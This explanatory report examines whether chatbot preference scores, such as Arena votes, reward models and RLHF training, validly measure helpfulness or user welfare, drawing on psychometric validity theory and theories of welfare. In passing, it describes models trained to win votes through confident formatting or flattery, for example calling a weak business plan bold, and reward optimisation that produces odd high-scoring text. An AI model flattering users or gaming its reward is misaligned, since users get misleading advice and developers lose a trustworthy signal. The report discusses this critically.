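# Can preference and helpfulness scores for language models stand in for user welfare? The view from psychometrics

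## How preference and helpfulness scores are produced and used

Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, need to tell whether a new model is better than the last. When a question has a known right answer, they can check the model's answer against it, but most of what people ask a chatbot has no such answer. So developers and outside evaluators ask people which answer they prefer, or use a program that imitates their judgments, and turn the results into a score. Public rankings use these scores, and developers also train their models to raise them.

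For example, a tenant writes that her landlord has kept her deposit, asks what she can do, and sees two answers side by side. The first is four sentences long, asks which country she lives in, and tells her to find the inventory she signed when she moved in. The second has headings, a bulleted plan and a ready-made letter giving the landlord fourteen days to pay. She likes the letter and votes for the second answer before she has sent anything, without knowing whether fourteen days is the correct deadline.

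On a public leaderboard, her vote is combined with thousands of others and slightly raises the score of the model that wrote the letter. In a training set, it becomes a record that she preferred one answer to another for this request, and developers use such records to make later models answer more like the preferred one. Neither the leaderboard nor the training set records whether the landlord paid.

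### From votes to a leaderboard

The best-known collector of such votes is Arena, a website that university researchers launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company called LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. By June 2026 Arena counted more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

Voting on Arena works much as in the tenant's case. A user types any request, reads answers from two models whose names the site hides, and picks one. The site reveals the names only after the vote, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Only votes on hidden models count toward the ranking, according to its *FAQ*. A user who cannot choose may keep chatting, or press "tie" or "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explained in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that the site asks for a choice instead of a grade because it is hard to hold a large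 crowd of strangers to one grading standard.

*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 of these votes from April to July 2025. Voters chose a winner in 72.5% of cases, and the remaining 27.5% were ties, including "both bad" votes. About 30% of the requests concerned programming and software, which suggests developers are heavily over-represented among the voters.

A pile of pairwise choices is not yet a ranking. Arena gets from one to the other with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 whose ancestry Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, trace to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work on comparative judgement in the 1920s. It gives each competitor i a single score sᵢ and assumes that the log-odds of i beating j equal the difference between their scores:

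ln [ P(i beats j) / P(j beats i) ] = sᵢ − sⱼ

A computer then searches for the scores that make the actual votes most probable. These raw scores are small decimals, so Arena rescales them to match Elo ratings in chess, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call this step purely cosmetic in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*.

Suppose one model leads another by 100 points. The odds in its favour are 10 to the power 100/400, or about 1.78 to 1, and 1.78 divided by 2.78 gives a win rate of 64%. (That figure has ties folded into it. When the research group LMSYS, which then ran the site, adopted the Bradley–Terry model, it counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) sets out. So 64% could mean 50 wins, 28 ties and 22 losses in a hundred.)

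Gaps at the top of the real leaderboard are much smaller. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the general ranking with 1527 points, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The tenth model had 1501 points and the thirtieth had 1482. By the formula, the leader would beat the tenth model about 54% of the time and the thirtieth about 56%. Carbon's score had a margin of error of ±10 points, so its interval overlapped with those of the next two models. For this reason, Arena now publishes the best and worst rank that the margins of error allow beside each model's rank.

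Only differences between scores matter in this formula, so adding 500 points to every model's score changes none of the predictions. No score therefore marks the point at which answers become useful, and if every model became equally worse at deposit disputes, the scores could stay the same. A fit that treats "both bad" as a tie also cannot distinguish a user who found two answers worthless from one who found both excellent. The formula also assumes that one number per model is enough, which researchers have since tested.

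Arena cleans its vote data before and during the fit. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it limits how many copies of a very common prompt enter the calculation (which removes around 10% of votes), throws out conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its name, and discards votes from people whose voting pattern looks arbitrary. It also gives extra weight to pairings that occur rarely. To separate a model's style from its substance, Arena added terms to the formula for answer length and for formatting such as headers, bold type and lists. In May 2026 it began to count votes from ordinary chats that the site converts into comparisons. It found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns, so it added terms for both.

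Arena's corrections all look reasonable, but some of them are decisions about what should count as better, and they change how much weight the tenant's vote for a neatly formatted letter gets.

### Ratings, thumbs and paid panels

With numerical ratings, raters grade each answer on a scale, such as one to five stars or seven points from poor to excellent. A rater who thinks both answers are useless can give both a low number, which a forced choice does not allow. However, one rater's four may be another's three, a problem that Chiang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

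The thumbs up or down under a chatbot's reply is the crudest grade and the cheapest to collect, because customers give it while they use the chatbot. They usually see only one answer, so they judge it against what they expected. The score leaves out people who never click. Companies can also infer approval from behaviour without asking for a rating. In June 2026, Arena launched a separate ranking for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), which uses signals such as whether users download the resulting file, ask for another attempt or express disapproval.

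Paid panels give the evaluator more control over who judges and how carefully. Petrova and colleagues, who work for the research-recruitment company Prolific, recruited 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain across 22 demographic groups. Each participant exchanged at least three messages with two unnamed models at once, then compared them on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and safety, and chose an overall winner. Participants declared a tie 10% of the time on the overall question but 65% of the time on trust and safety, so they often chose a winner between models they had rated equal on trust and safety.

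Many developers use the word "helpful" in their datasets' names or instructions. One example is Anthropic's early collection of "helpful and harmless" comparisons, which Chiang and colleagues list as having 338,704 conversations from 143 people, compared with 243,329 conversations from about 90,000 people in their own data. The word describes what the developers wanted to capture, but the data are still choices between answers.

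### Reward models, model judges and preference training

A training run may need scores for millions of answers, and collecting them from people is slow and expensive. Developers therefore build a reward model, a language model retrained to output a single number, the reward, for a request and an answer. They train it on recorded choices, such as the tenant's, until the preferred answer tends to get the higher reward. This training usually uses the Bradley–Terry model again, so the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards. A difference of 0.58 corresponds to a probability of 64%, the same as a 100-point gap on Arena.

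A leaderboard score applies to a whole model, across everything that voters happened to ask, while a reward model scores one answer to one request, including answers no person has ever read.

Developers can also skip the retraining and instruct a strong general-purpose model to compare two answers, or to grade one against written criteria. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). It is quick and cheap but has its own biases, so Petrova and colleagues used a model judge only to help explain their participants' choices, never to produce the ranking. A more basic limit is that if developers check a judge only by how often it agrees with human voters, even a judge that always agrees with them is no more accurate about the tenant's deposit than they were.

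Preference training uses these scores to change the model. Developers start with a model that already writes fluently, have it produce several answers to each of many requests, and score the answers with a reward model or a judge. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so, and the cycle repeats with fresh answers from the adjusted model. Engineers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point, because otherwise the model can end up writing odd text that happens to score well. With a reward model fitted to human choices, the procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, leaves out the separate reward model and adjusts the weights straight from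 the recorded pairs. In October 2024 LMArena wrote that most language models go through optimisation against a judge or reward model of this sort. (Developers also train on mathematics and code with checkable answers, where nobody's preference need enter.)

### Four uses of one number

People use preference scores to describe models, choose between them, decide whether to release them, and train them. Some of these uses require more trust in the score than others.

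As a description, Carbon's score of 1527 points means only that visitors to one website, making their own requests, picked its answers a bit more often than those of its rivals. IT之家 warns in a note to its digest that the ranking reflects users' subjective preferences and does not test absolute ability.

Suppose a housing charity wants a chatbot for its advice line and picks the highest-ranked model it can afford. The charity is assuming that the preferences of Arena's visitors, who ask many questions about code, also apply to tenants in trouble. Jung and colleagues observe that leaderboards guide deployment decisions of this kind, although the person choosing the model had no say in which requests went into the ranking.

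When a developer releases the higher-scoring of two candidate versions, the scores determine which one millions of people will use. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena lets developers test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels, normally until each has at least 1,000 votes, and shares the results with them privately. In June 2025, LMArena told its users that their preferences had already changed which models get released. If voters favor a well-presented letter without noticing that it gives the wrong deadline, their votes can help a model that makes such errors get released.

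Training relies on the score most heavily. A release decision picks from a handful of finished models, whereas training searches a vast range of answers and keeps whatever raises the score, which could be better legal advice or just more confidently worded letters. The same votes can be used for both release decisions and training. Arena tells users in *How It Works* that it passes some of their feedback to developers to help them build better models.

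### Measure, construct and criterion

A driving theory test illustrates three terms from psychometrics, the theory of mental and educational measurement. The questions and marking scheme are the *measure*, the procedure that yields the score. Knowledge of safe driving is the *construct*, the attribute that examiners want the score to reflect but cannot observe directly. Accidents in the first year on the road would be a *criterion*, an outcome outside the test that the score should track.

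In the tenant's case, the measure consists of two unlabelled answers, one click and a Bradley–Terry fit. The construct is usually helpfulness, meaning how far an answer lets the user achieve her goal. A criterion could be whether she had her deposit back three months later. Her welfare, meaning how well her life goes, is broader still, since she might recover the money but damage her relationship with a landlord she has to keep renting from.

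Her vote is surely some evidence about all this. She knows her own situation better than any evaluator does, and she read both answers. But she voted before the letter had done anything for her, and she lacked the legal knowledge to check it. Can we then read a higher preference score as a sign that users are better off? If we can for models that nobody tuned to the score, can we still do so once developers build models to raise it?

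## What validity means in psychometrics

Psychologists faced the same kind of question about intelligence tests long before it arose for chatbots. An examiner can count a child's correct answers but cannot observe the child's intelligence to check the score against it. Psychometricians call a score *valid* when people are justified in reading it as a sign of such an attribute, and they have argued for about a century over what validity consists of. Their disagreement matters for preference scores because the same leaderboard can be valid on one account of validity and invalid on another.

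### Content, criterion and construct

Early psychometricians mostly treated validity as a correlation. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* recounts that Bingham defined it in 1937 as the correlation between test scores and some other objective measure of the same thing, and that Guilford wrote in 1946 that a test is valid for anything it correlates with. Guilford's definition is so broad that Arena rankings would be a valid measure of price if expensive models tended to rank higher.

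In the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association drew finer distinctions. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, wrote *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which most later work starts from. The paper describes four types of validity: predictive, concurrent, content and construct. Later writers usually merge predictive and concurrent validity into *criterion validity*.

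To study criterion validity, a researcher gives people the test, measures the criterion independently, and correlates the two. The study is predictive if the criterion comes later and concurrent if it comes at about the same time. An employer who tests job applicants with wooden blocks may care about the scores only because they predict good work. For the tenant's letter, a predictive study would compare votes with deposits recovered three months later.

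*Content validity* is the extent to which the questions on a test cover what it is meant to measure. To establish it, the researcher defines the whole range of tasks that matter and samples from it systematically. A driving theory test with forty questions on parking and none on speed would lack content validity. Arena's requests are whatever its visitors type, and many are about code, so a housing charity cannot treat them as a sample of the calls it receives.

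Researchers turn to *construct validity* when they don't accept any criterion or range of tasks as a full definition of what they want to measure. Helpfulness is an example, because no single outcome can measure it across different kinds of requests. Recovering the money is a fair criterion for help with a deposit dispute, but not for help with a wedding speech, a software bug or a question about grief.

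### A network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl explain the procedure with an imaginary test, X. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. Anyone who only wants to predict sweating can stop there. But suppose the test's author claims that X measures proneness to anxiety. It might measure academic ambition instead, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news. So the author collects more results. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible, which counts against ambition, so the results as a whole support the anxiety interpretation.

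Cronbach and Meehl use the term *nomological network* for the set of laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observable things. On their view, a construct gets its meaning from its place in this network. A network for helpfulness might include the prediction that people who get more helpful answers finish more of what they set out to do, and still approve of the answers once they have learned the facts. It might also include the prediction that bold headings matter only so far as they make an answer easier to use. If votes turned out to depend heavily on headings and hardly at all on whether people finished their tasks, "helpfulness" would be the wrong name for what the votes measure.

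A failed prediction is harder to interpret. If votes did not predict recovered deposits, the votes might be a poor measure, the theory might be wrong (perhaps landlords ignore even excellent letters), or the researcher might have run the study badly.

Cronbach and Meehl doubt that one number can usually express construct validity, but they show how to put limits on it. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in the creativity scores comes from something other than creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for creativity, 0.60², or 36%, is a tentative lower limit on creativity's share, which therefore lies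 between 36% and 84%. A researcher could try the same calculation with preference scores and answer length, but would first have to decide how much length belongs to helpfulness, since a letter that is longer because it states the legal deadline is probably better for it.

The criterion can be as doubtful as the test. In another of their examples, a psychiatrist rates a patient as rigid, and the deciding evidence was that the patient leaned over to straighten a blotter on the desk. A researcher who uses that rating to judge a test of rigidity has no reason to trust it more than the test. Still, a poor criterion can get measurement started. People first judged temperature by touch, then found that a column of mercury roughly agreed with touch and gave much more regular results. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale won acceptance because it agreed with teachers' opinions of their pupils, and psychologists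 later trusted the scale more than the teachers.

Votes could serve as a crude first check on better measures of help, as the teachers' judgments did. But preference scores need successes comparable to those of the thermometer. It replaced touch as a way to judge temperature because different observers got the same reading from it and because samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading.

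Psychologists themselves have often skipped this work. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, reports that few researchers use nomological networks to quantify construct validity, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* recommends replacing the networks with theories judged by their explanatory power.

### Messick on consequences

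Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the American testing organisation ETS, thought the separate types of validity had become an excuse to collect one convenient kind of evidence and stop. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he argued that validity is a single overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support both the meaning people give to a score and the actions they take because of it. Content and criterion evidence contribute to that judgement as parts of construct validity. He also allowed scores to describe objects and institutions as well as people, and gave the quality of artistic products as an example, so his scheme can include a score for a language model.

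He names two main ways a score can go wrong. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the measure misses part of the construct, as votes do if voters cannot tell a right deadline from a wrong one. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that something outside the construct affects the scores, as when weak readers fail a history exam because its prose is difficult. The irrelevant factor can also raise scores, as when a pupil who already knows the passage in a reading test scores higher than her reading ability warrants.

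Messick admits that people will disagree about what is irrelevant. Skill in communicating mathematics could contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge but belong in a test of "mathematical power", a broader construct that American teachers had adopted. The layout of legal advice raises the same difficulty. A clear layout has little to do with whether the advice is correct, but a frightened tenant may be unable to use correct advice without it.

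To keep evaluators from overlooking something, he lists six aspects of validity. Each raises a question about a preference leaderboard:

| Aspect | Question for a preference leaderboard |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the requests cover the problems that users need help with? |
| Substantive | What do voters do when they compare answers, and do they check any facts? |
| Structural | Does one number per model suit the way helpfulness is made up? |
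| Generalisability | Would other voters and other requests produce the same order? |
| External | Do the scores agree with other measures of help, and differ from measures of other things? |
| Consequential | What happens to users when developers act on the ranking? |

The last row is the controversial one. Messick counts a bad consequence against validity only when it comes from a fault in the measurement. If tenants lose claims because voters rewarded confident letters that gave wrong deadlines, the harm counts against validity. But suppose a ranking correctly places a chatbot first, and the chatbot is so good that a law firm buys it and lays off its paralegals. Those layoffs are a matter for social policy, because the ranking was right about the chatbot.

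### Validation as an argument

Michael Kane made the task more manageable by treating validation as an argument. An evaluator writes down every assumption between the score and the decision, then looks for evidence for the assumptions that most need it. Strong evidence for one assumption does not support the others. Messick describes how Kane applied this method in 1992, with seven assumptions for a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Using such a test this way assumes, for example, that calculus depends on the algebra tested, that a student would score similarly on a different set of questions, and that the college has a sound way to tell who succeeded in calculus.

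Messick worried that a validity argument can look complete and still leave something out. Kane's seven assumptions did not cover how the test added up marks. Because the marks were added together, a student who was excellent at some algebra skills could make up for being hopeless at others that calculus requires. In a preference vote, a pleasant tone and a neat template can likewise outweigh a wrong deadline.

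### Does the attribute cause the score?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, rejected most of this as needlessly complicated. They argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, researchers should study how the attribute affects the scores and spend less effort on correlations with other attributes.

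The causal condition can change whether a leaderboard counts as valid. If larger models gave better legal advice and also wrote more elegantly, but voters responded only to the elegance, votes would still correlate with good advice across models and might even predict recovered deposits. The votes would do well in a study of criterion validity. But the quality of the advice would not have affected them, so on the causal account they do not measure it. A developer could break the correlation by training a model for elegance alone.

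### A property of the test or of its use?

*Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism* (Hood, 2009) explains that Borsboom and colleagues treat validity as a property of measuring instruments, while Messick treats it as a property of the inferences people draw from scores. Cronbach and Meehl had already leaned towards Messick's view when they wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

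The profession's official definition of validity is close to Messick's. The current (2014) edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies publish jointly, defines validity as how far "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses of tests" (quoted in Shepard, 2016). A committee was revising this edition in spring 2026. The American Educational Research Association (AERA) asked its members to comment on proposed changes, and the programme of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026), lists a session on the revision for 10 April.

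Under the *Standards*, Arena can be judged valid or invalid only for a particular purpose. Its ranking may be a valid guide to what Arena's visitors prefer, but not for a charity choosing a chatbot for tenants. Under the causal view, Arena is valid if models differ in some real attribute, such as general helpfulness, and those differences produce the votes. Its validity is then the same whoever uses the ranking, and whether the charity should rely on it is a separate decision.

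Both views have drawbacks. If a model can be superb at code and poor at housing law, "general helpfulness" may not exist as one attribute. On the causal view, no ranking could then validly measure it, however useful people found the ranking. The *Standards*' definition mixes questions of measurement with questions of policy, which Borsboom and other critics dislike. Shepard defends the mixture because people design tests for particular uses, so evidence has to show that a test is adequate for its purpose. That seems right for preference scores, which people use for such different purposes. The causal condition is still worth keeping as one part of the evidence, because it matters a great deal once someone tries to raise the score.

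### What benchmark authors do in practice

Few people who build tests for language models have training in psychometrics. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how far their practice meets such standards. They searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, a language model screened those down to 522, and human reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Twenty-nine experts then answered a fixed set of questions about each paper.

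Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, and 47.8% of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the thing being measured had several components, which the reviewers recommend measuring separately. All the questions came from conveniently available datasets in 12.3% of benchmarks, and some did in another 27.0%. Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

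About half the papers (53.4%) gave evidence of construct validity, by a lenient count that included papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing models.

These figures depend on the experts' judgement. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The review also mostly covers tests with right answers. Of the benchmarks, 81.3% scored answers at least partly by exact match, and only 13.0% used any human ratings. Arena handles uncertainty better than most of them because it publishes margins of error. But its votes don't show what happened to the voter's problem afterwards, which is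 the most important evidence for a claim about helpfulness.

### Proposals for better measures, and an objection

Some researchers now want to bring psychometric theory into benchmark design from the start. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares the three main accounts of validity and prefers Cronbach and Meehl's. Freiesleben argues that the causal account is too demanding, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess an attribute such as reasoning, beyond behaving in certain ways, and that Messick's and Kane's approach gives researchers little help in working out what reasoning is. Freiesleben proposes that researchers draw up the nomological network before they write any test questions, beginning with an established theory of human abilities in which reasoning has known relations to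 abilities such as working memory and processing speed. Language models have an advantage as subjects, since a researcher can give the same model hundreds of tests.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adapts the factor models that psychologists often use to look for a few underlying abilities that would explain why people who do well on one test do well on others. Applied to language models, ordinary factor models tend to find one dominant "ability" that mostly reflects model size. Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which a language model's size influences its abilities, and those abilities influence its benchmark scores, with room for measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, it fitted better than ordinary factor models on measures that reward simplicity. It also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately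 than observational scaling laws, an earlier method that condenses a language model's known benchmark scores into a few numbers and uses them to predict new scores. Arena's Bradley–Terry scores are also hidden quantities inferred from observed results, and a good fit does not prove that they measure helpfulness.

Freiesleben raises the objection that theories of human minds may not hold for language models. A person who reasons well usually has a good working memory, but nobody knows whether the same is true of models. Freiesleben replies that people will understand "reasoning" in its human sense anyway, so the human theory is a sensible place to begin, even if the final network for models looks different.

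For preference scores there is a more direct reply. People make the judgements, and people receive the benefits. To ask whether a tenant can recognise good advice, or whether good advice leaves her better off, one needs no theory of the model's mind. (When a program imitates voters, the judgements it copies are still human.)

This answers most of the objection, but not all of it. People learned to judge advice from human advisers such as solicitors, and an adviser who writes a careful, well-organised letter has often taken trouble over the facts. A language model can write such a letter whether or not the facts are right, so the same cue may mislead people who use chatbots.

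### The argument a preference score needs

In Kane's manner, one can write out what must be true before a developer may treat a higher preference score as a sign that users are better off:

1. *Votes record raters' judgements on a consistent scale.* The tenant's click reflects a view that one letter is better, and "better" means much the same from one vote to the next. If voters click at random, or switch standards between requests, the scores have no clear meaning.
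2. *The judgements generalise to other raters, prompts and times.* The charity's callers would tend to agree with Arena's visitors, on questions about housing, and next year as well as today.
3. *The judgements rest on how far the answers help.* The causal condition belongs here. Voters must prefer the better letter because it would help more, and not because of some feature that happens to go with good advice.
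4. *Judged help predicts real benefit.* The tenant may sincerely try to pick the more useful letter and still be wrong, because she does not know the legal deadline.
5. *The link survives optimisation.* Scores must keep their connection to benefit after developers have trained models to raise them.

Cronbach and Meehl discuss a point similar to premise 5. If coaching raises a pupil's test marks and also improves her intellectual work in school, the higher marks reflect a real improvement, but if it improves only her test-taking, the test is a poor measure of intellect. Training a model on preference votes is like coaching in that it may improve the model's advice or only its skill at winning votes.

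Some uses of a score need only part of the argument. A newspaper that reports which chatbot Arena's visitors like best needs little more than premise 1 and enough votes. The charity also needs the next three premises, and it should worry about premise 5 if developers tuned the models on votes before the charity chose one. A developer who trains on the score needs all five.

Moderately good evidence at each step can still leave a weak connection overall. Suppose, for illustration, that votes correlate 0.5 with how much voters think an answer helps, and that this judgement correlates 0.5 with real benefit. If the relations are linear and nothing else connects votes to benefit, votes correlate 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, with benefit. Squaring that shows that votes would account for about 6% of the variation in benefit.

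## Preference, helpfulness and welfare as separate constructs

Votes, help and benefit can be weakly correlated only if they are different things, and a few cases show where they differ.

A student gives a chatbot a calculus problem and gets two answers. In one, the chatbot provides a finished solution that she can copy. In the other, it gives the first step and asks her to try the next. She votes for the finished solution. That was also the more helpful answer if she only wants to hand in her homework, but the other would probably have helped more if she is trying to pass an exam. She may know this and still prefer the solution because she is tired.

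Suppose a founder asks a language model about his plan to rent out umbrellas by monthly subscription and gets two answers. One calls the plan bold, and the other points out that three months' fees would buy an umbrella. He prefers the praise, but he hasn't knowingly given anything up for it, since he wants his company to survive and takes the praise as a sign that it will.

A reader asks for a short poem about rain, gets two, and likes the second better. She isn't relying on the poem to pass an exam or learn facts, so any benefit seems to come from enjoying it. Preferring the second poem may therefore be the same as benefiting more from it.

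Helpfulness also differs from welfare. Suppose a man who is furious with his manager asks a chatbot for a resignation letter that will end the relationship for good. The chatbot writes an excellent one. He sends it and regrets it within a week. The answer was helpful because it let him do what he was trying to do, but it left him worse off, whereas a useless answer might have kept him in his job.

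### What developers mean by "helpful"

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, set out Anthropic's influential goal of an assistant that is "helpful, honest, and harmless". They use "helpful" in three ways. In the main text, they describe a helpful model as one that clearly attempts the task, asks for details it needs and redirects ill-informed requests, which is close to this report's definition of helpfulness. To collect data, they showed users two responses and typically asked them to pick the more helpful and honest one, so they recorded a preference. In an appendix, they describe a helpful assistant as one that always tries to do what is in "the humans' best interests", which is a definition based on welfare.

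The appendix to the paper that introduced the helpful, honest and harmless framework leaves open whether an assistant should track people's preferences, their idealised preferences or their wellbeing. It warns that developers may implicitly adopt an answer through their training choices. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) interprets the framework as based on human interests, with honesty valuable mainly because it makes an assistant more helpful and less harmful.

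*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" for themselves, because they wanted to test training methods, not define the word. One crowdworker could have preferred a finished calculus solution and another a lesson in how to solve the problem, and the dataset would record both choices as judgements of helpfulness.

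Anthropic's current account is much fuller. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that helpfulness does not mean pleasing the user. They ask Claude to consider what a person is asking for, the goals behind the request, any unstated standards, and the person's autonomy and wellbeing. One of their examples resembles the student's case. Relying on Claude for a piece of code is fine if a person doesn't want to learn to write it, but not if she has said that she wants to improve. Their "helpfulness" covers what this section calls helpfulness and welfare, with autonomy limiting how far a model should pursue someone's welfare for her.

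OpenAI puts more weight on users' own aims. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, paired helpfulness with users' freedom to adapt the tool to their needs. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The foundation is "faithfulness to human intent", which OpenAI describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). This value corresponds to helpfulness, while welfare falls under another, "care", which includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one.

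Neither company's current document equates helpfulness with winning votes. A voter who follows either document still has to combine several considerations into one vote.

### What one number loses

Ergonomists faced this difficulty with ordinary software. The international standard ISO 9241-11, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), defines usability as how far particular users can achieve particular goals in a particular setting with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely they achieve the goals. Efficiency is the time, effort, money or materials they use relative to the results. Satisfaction is how far their physical, mental and emotional responses to using the product meet their needs and expectations.

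For the tenant with the withheld deposit, effectiveness would be how much of the money she recovered, efficiency would include the evenings she spent trying to recover it, and satisfaction would be how she felt about using the chatbot. ISO lists harm from use, such as lost money or damaged health, as a separate outcome that includes harm to people other than the user.

ISO also treats usability as an outcome of use rather than an attribute of a product. The tenant voted before she had used the letter, so her vote is closer to what ISO calls "user experience", a separate concept that includes people's reactions to use they only anticipate.

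Suppose 100 tenants use each of two chatbots. With the first, 80 recover their deposits and average satisfaction is 60 out of 100. With the second, 60 recover their deposits and average satisfaction is 80. A score that averages the two figures gives both chatbots 70, although a housing charity would much prefer the first. In a preference vote, each voter decides how much weight to give each outcome. Nobody records these weights, and they may differ between voters.

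The loss would matter little if the three parts rose and fell together. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, tested this using raw data from 73 usability studies. Measures of effectiveness, such as errors, correlated only 0.164 with measures of satisfaction, such as which product people preferred, so the two shared less than 3% of their variance (0.164 squared). Efficiency correlated 0.196 with satisfaction and 0.247 with effectiveness.

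*Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009) gives more support for using a single score. Its factor analysis of common usability metrics gave evidence of one underlying construct, general usability, though with separate objective and subjective factors. A preference vote would fall under the subjective factors. Both studies predate today's chatbots, for which the correlations could be higher or lower.

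Analysts can also use a single score in regressions and hypothesis tests, which is why *A Method to Standardize Usability Metrics into a Single Score* recommends one. They can still examine the separate measurements that make up that score, such as how many people completed the task, but a preference vote alone includes no such measurements.

### Three theories of welfare

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, according to whether they identify it with pleasure, satisfied desires or objective goods.

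Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. On this view, a vote can be evidence of welfare but cannot constitute it, because a vote is not itself a pleasure. In the case of the poem, the vote is good evidence of the reader's pleasure, although some readers vote for the poem they feel they ought to like. The founder's vote is evidence that he had a pleasant evening, but not of how he will feel during the next two years.

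On a desire theory, a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants. A vote comes closest to constituting welfare on this theory, since someone who prefers an answer and gets it has had a desire satisfied, though usually a trivial one. The tenant wants the letter only to get her deposit back, so her vote expresses a belief that the letter will work. The founder wants a sound plan, and being told that his plan is sound doesn't satisfy that desire. Many desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if she knew the relevant facts, so for them an uninformed vote is at best evidence of welfare. The reader may like the poem without wanting anything further from it, in which case her preference may nearly settle whether she is better off.

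In the third family of theories, some things, such as knowledge, friendship, health and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. On this view, the student who copies the solution loses something, even if she never misses it. A vote is not itself one of these goods, and it is evidence of them only when voters can recognise them and care about them. Some lists include autonomy, so deciding about her own homework would be good for the student, but the answer she chose might not be.

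### Preferences as evidence

In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman argues that people's preferences are evidence of what is good for them when they have their own benefit in mind and judge it well. Preferences can therefore be used as evidence without first choosing among these theories of welfare. He denies that satisfying a preference is itself what makes a person better off, because people can prefer things for somebody else's sake or because of false beliefs.

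Some votes meet these two conditions better than others. The tenant has her own benefit in mind, but a paid panellist judging a stranger's request, or an Arena visitor testing a riddle, may have no stake in the answer. The reader is an excellent judge of which poem she enjoys, while the founder is a poor judge of his own business plan. A leaderboard can therefore give decent evidence of benefit for some requests and poor evidence for others, and its overall score mixes them. Hausman's view supports using votes wherever both conditions hold, but someone has to check that they do.

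### Could preference be enough?

A developer could define helpfulness as whatever raters prefer, much as the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence in 1923 as what intelligence tests test. Anyone can apply such a definition without arguing about hidden attributes, and it prevents developers from replacing users' idea of help with their own. Any other measure of help would also rest on somebody's judgement, so there is a case for relying on the users'.

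On this definition, "helpful" cannot explain why voters prefer a model, because it only means that they prefer it. Voters also could not be mistaken about what is helpful, so the founder would count as having been helped with his umbrellas. Each new group of raters would define a new attribute, and a model that learned to flatter them would become more helpful by definition. A developer may still use the word this way, but a high score is then no reason by itself to expect that users will recover their deposits or pass their exams, and such outcomes are much of the reason to care about helpfulness.

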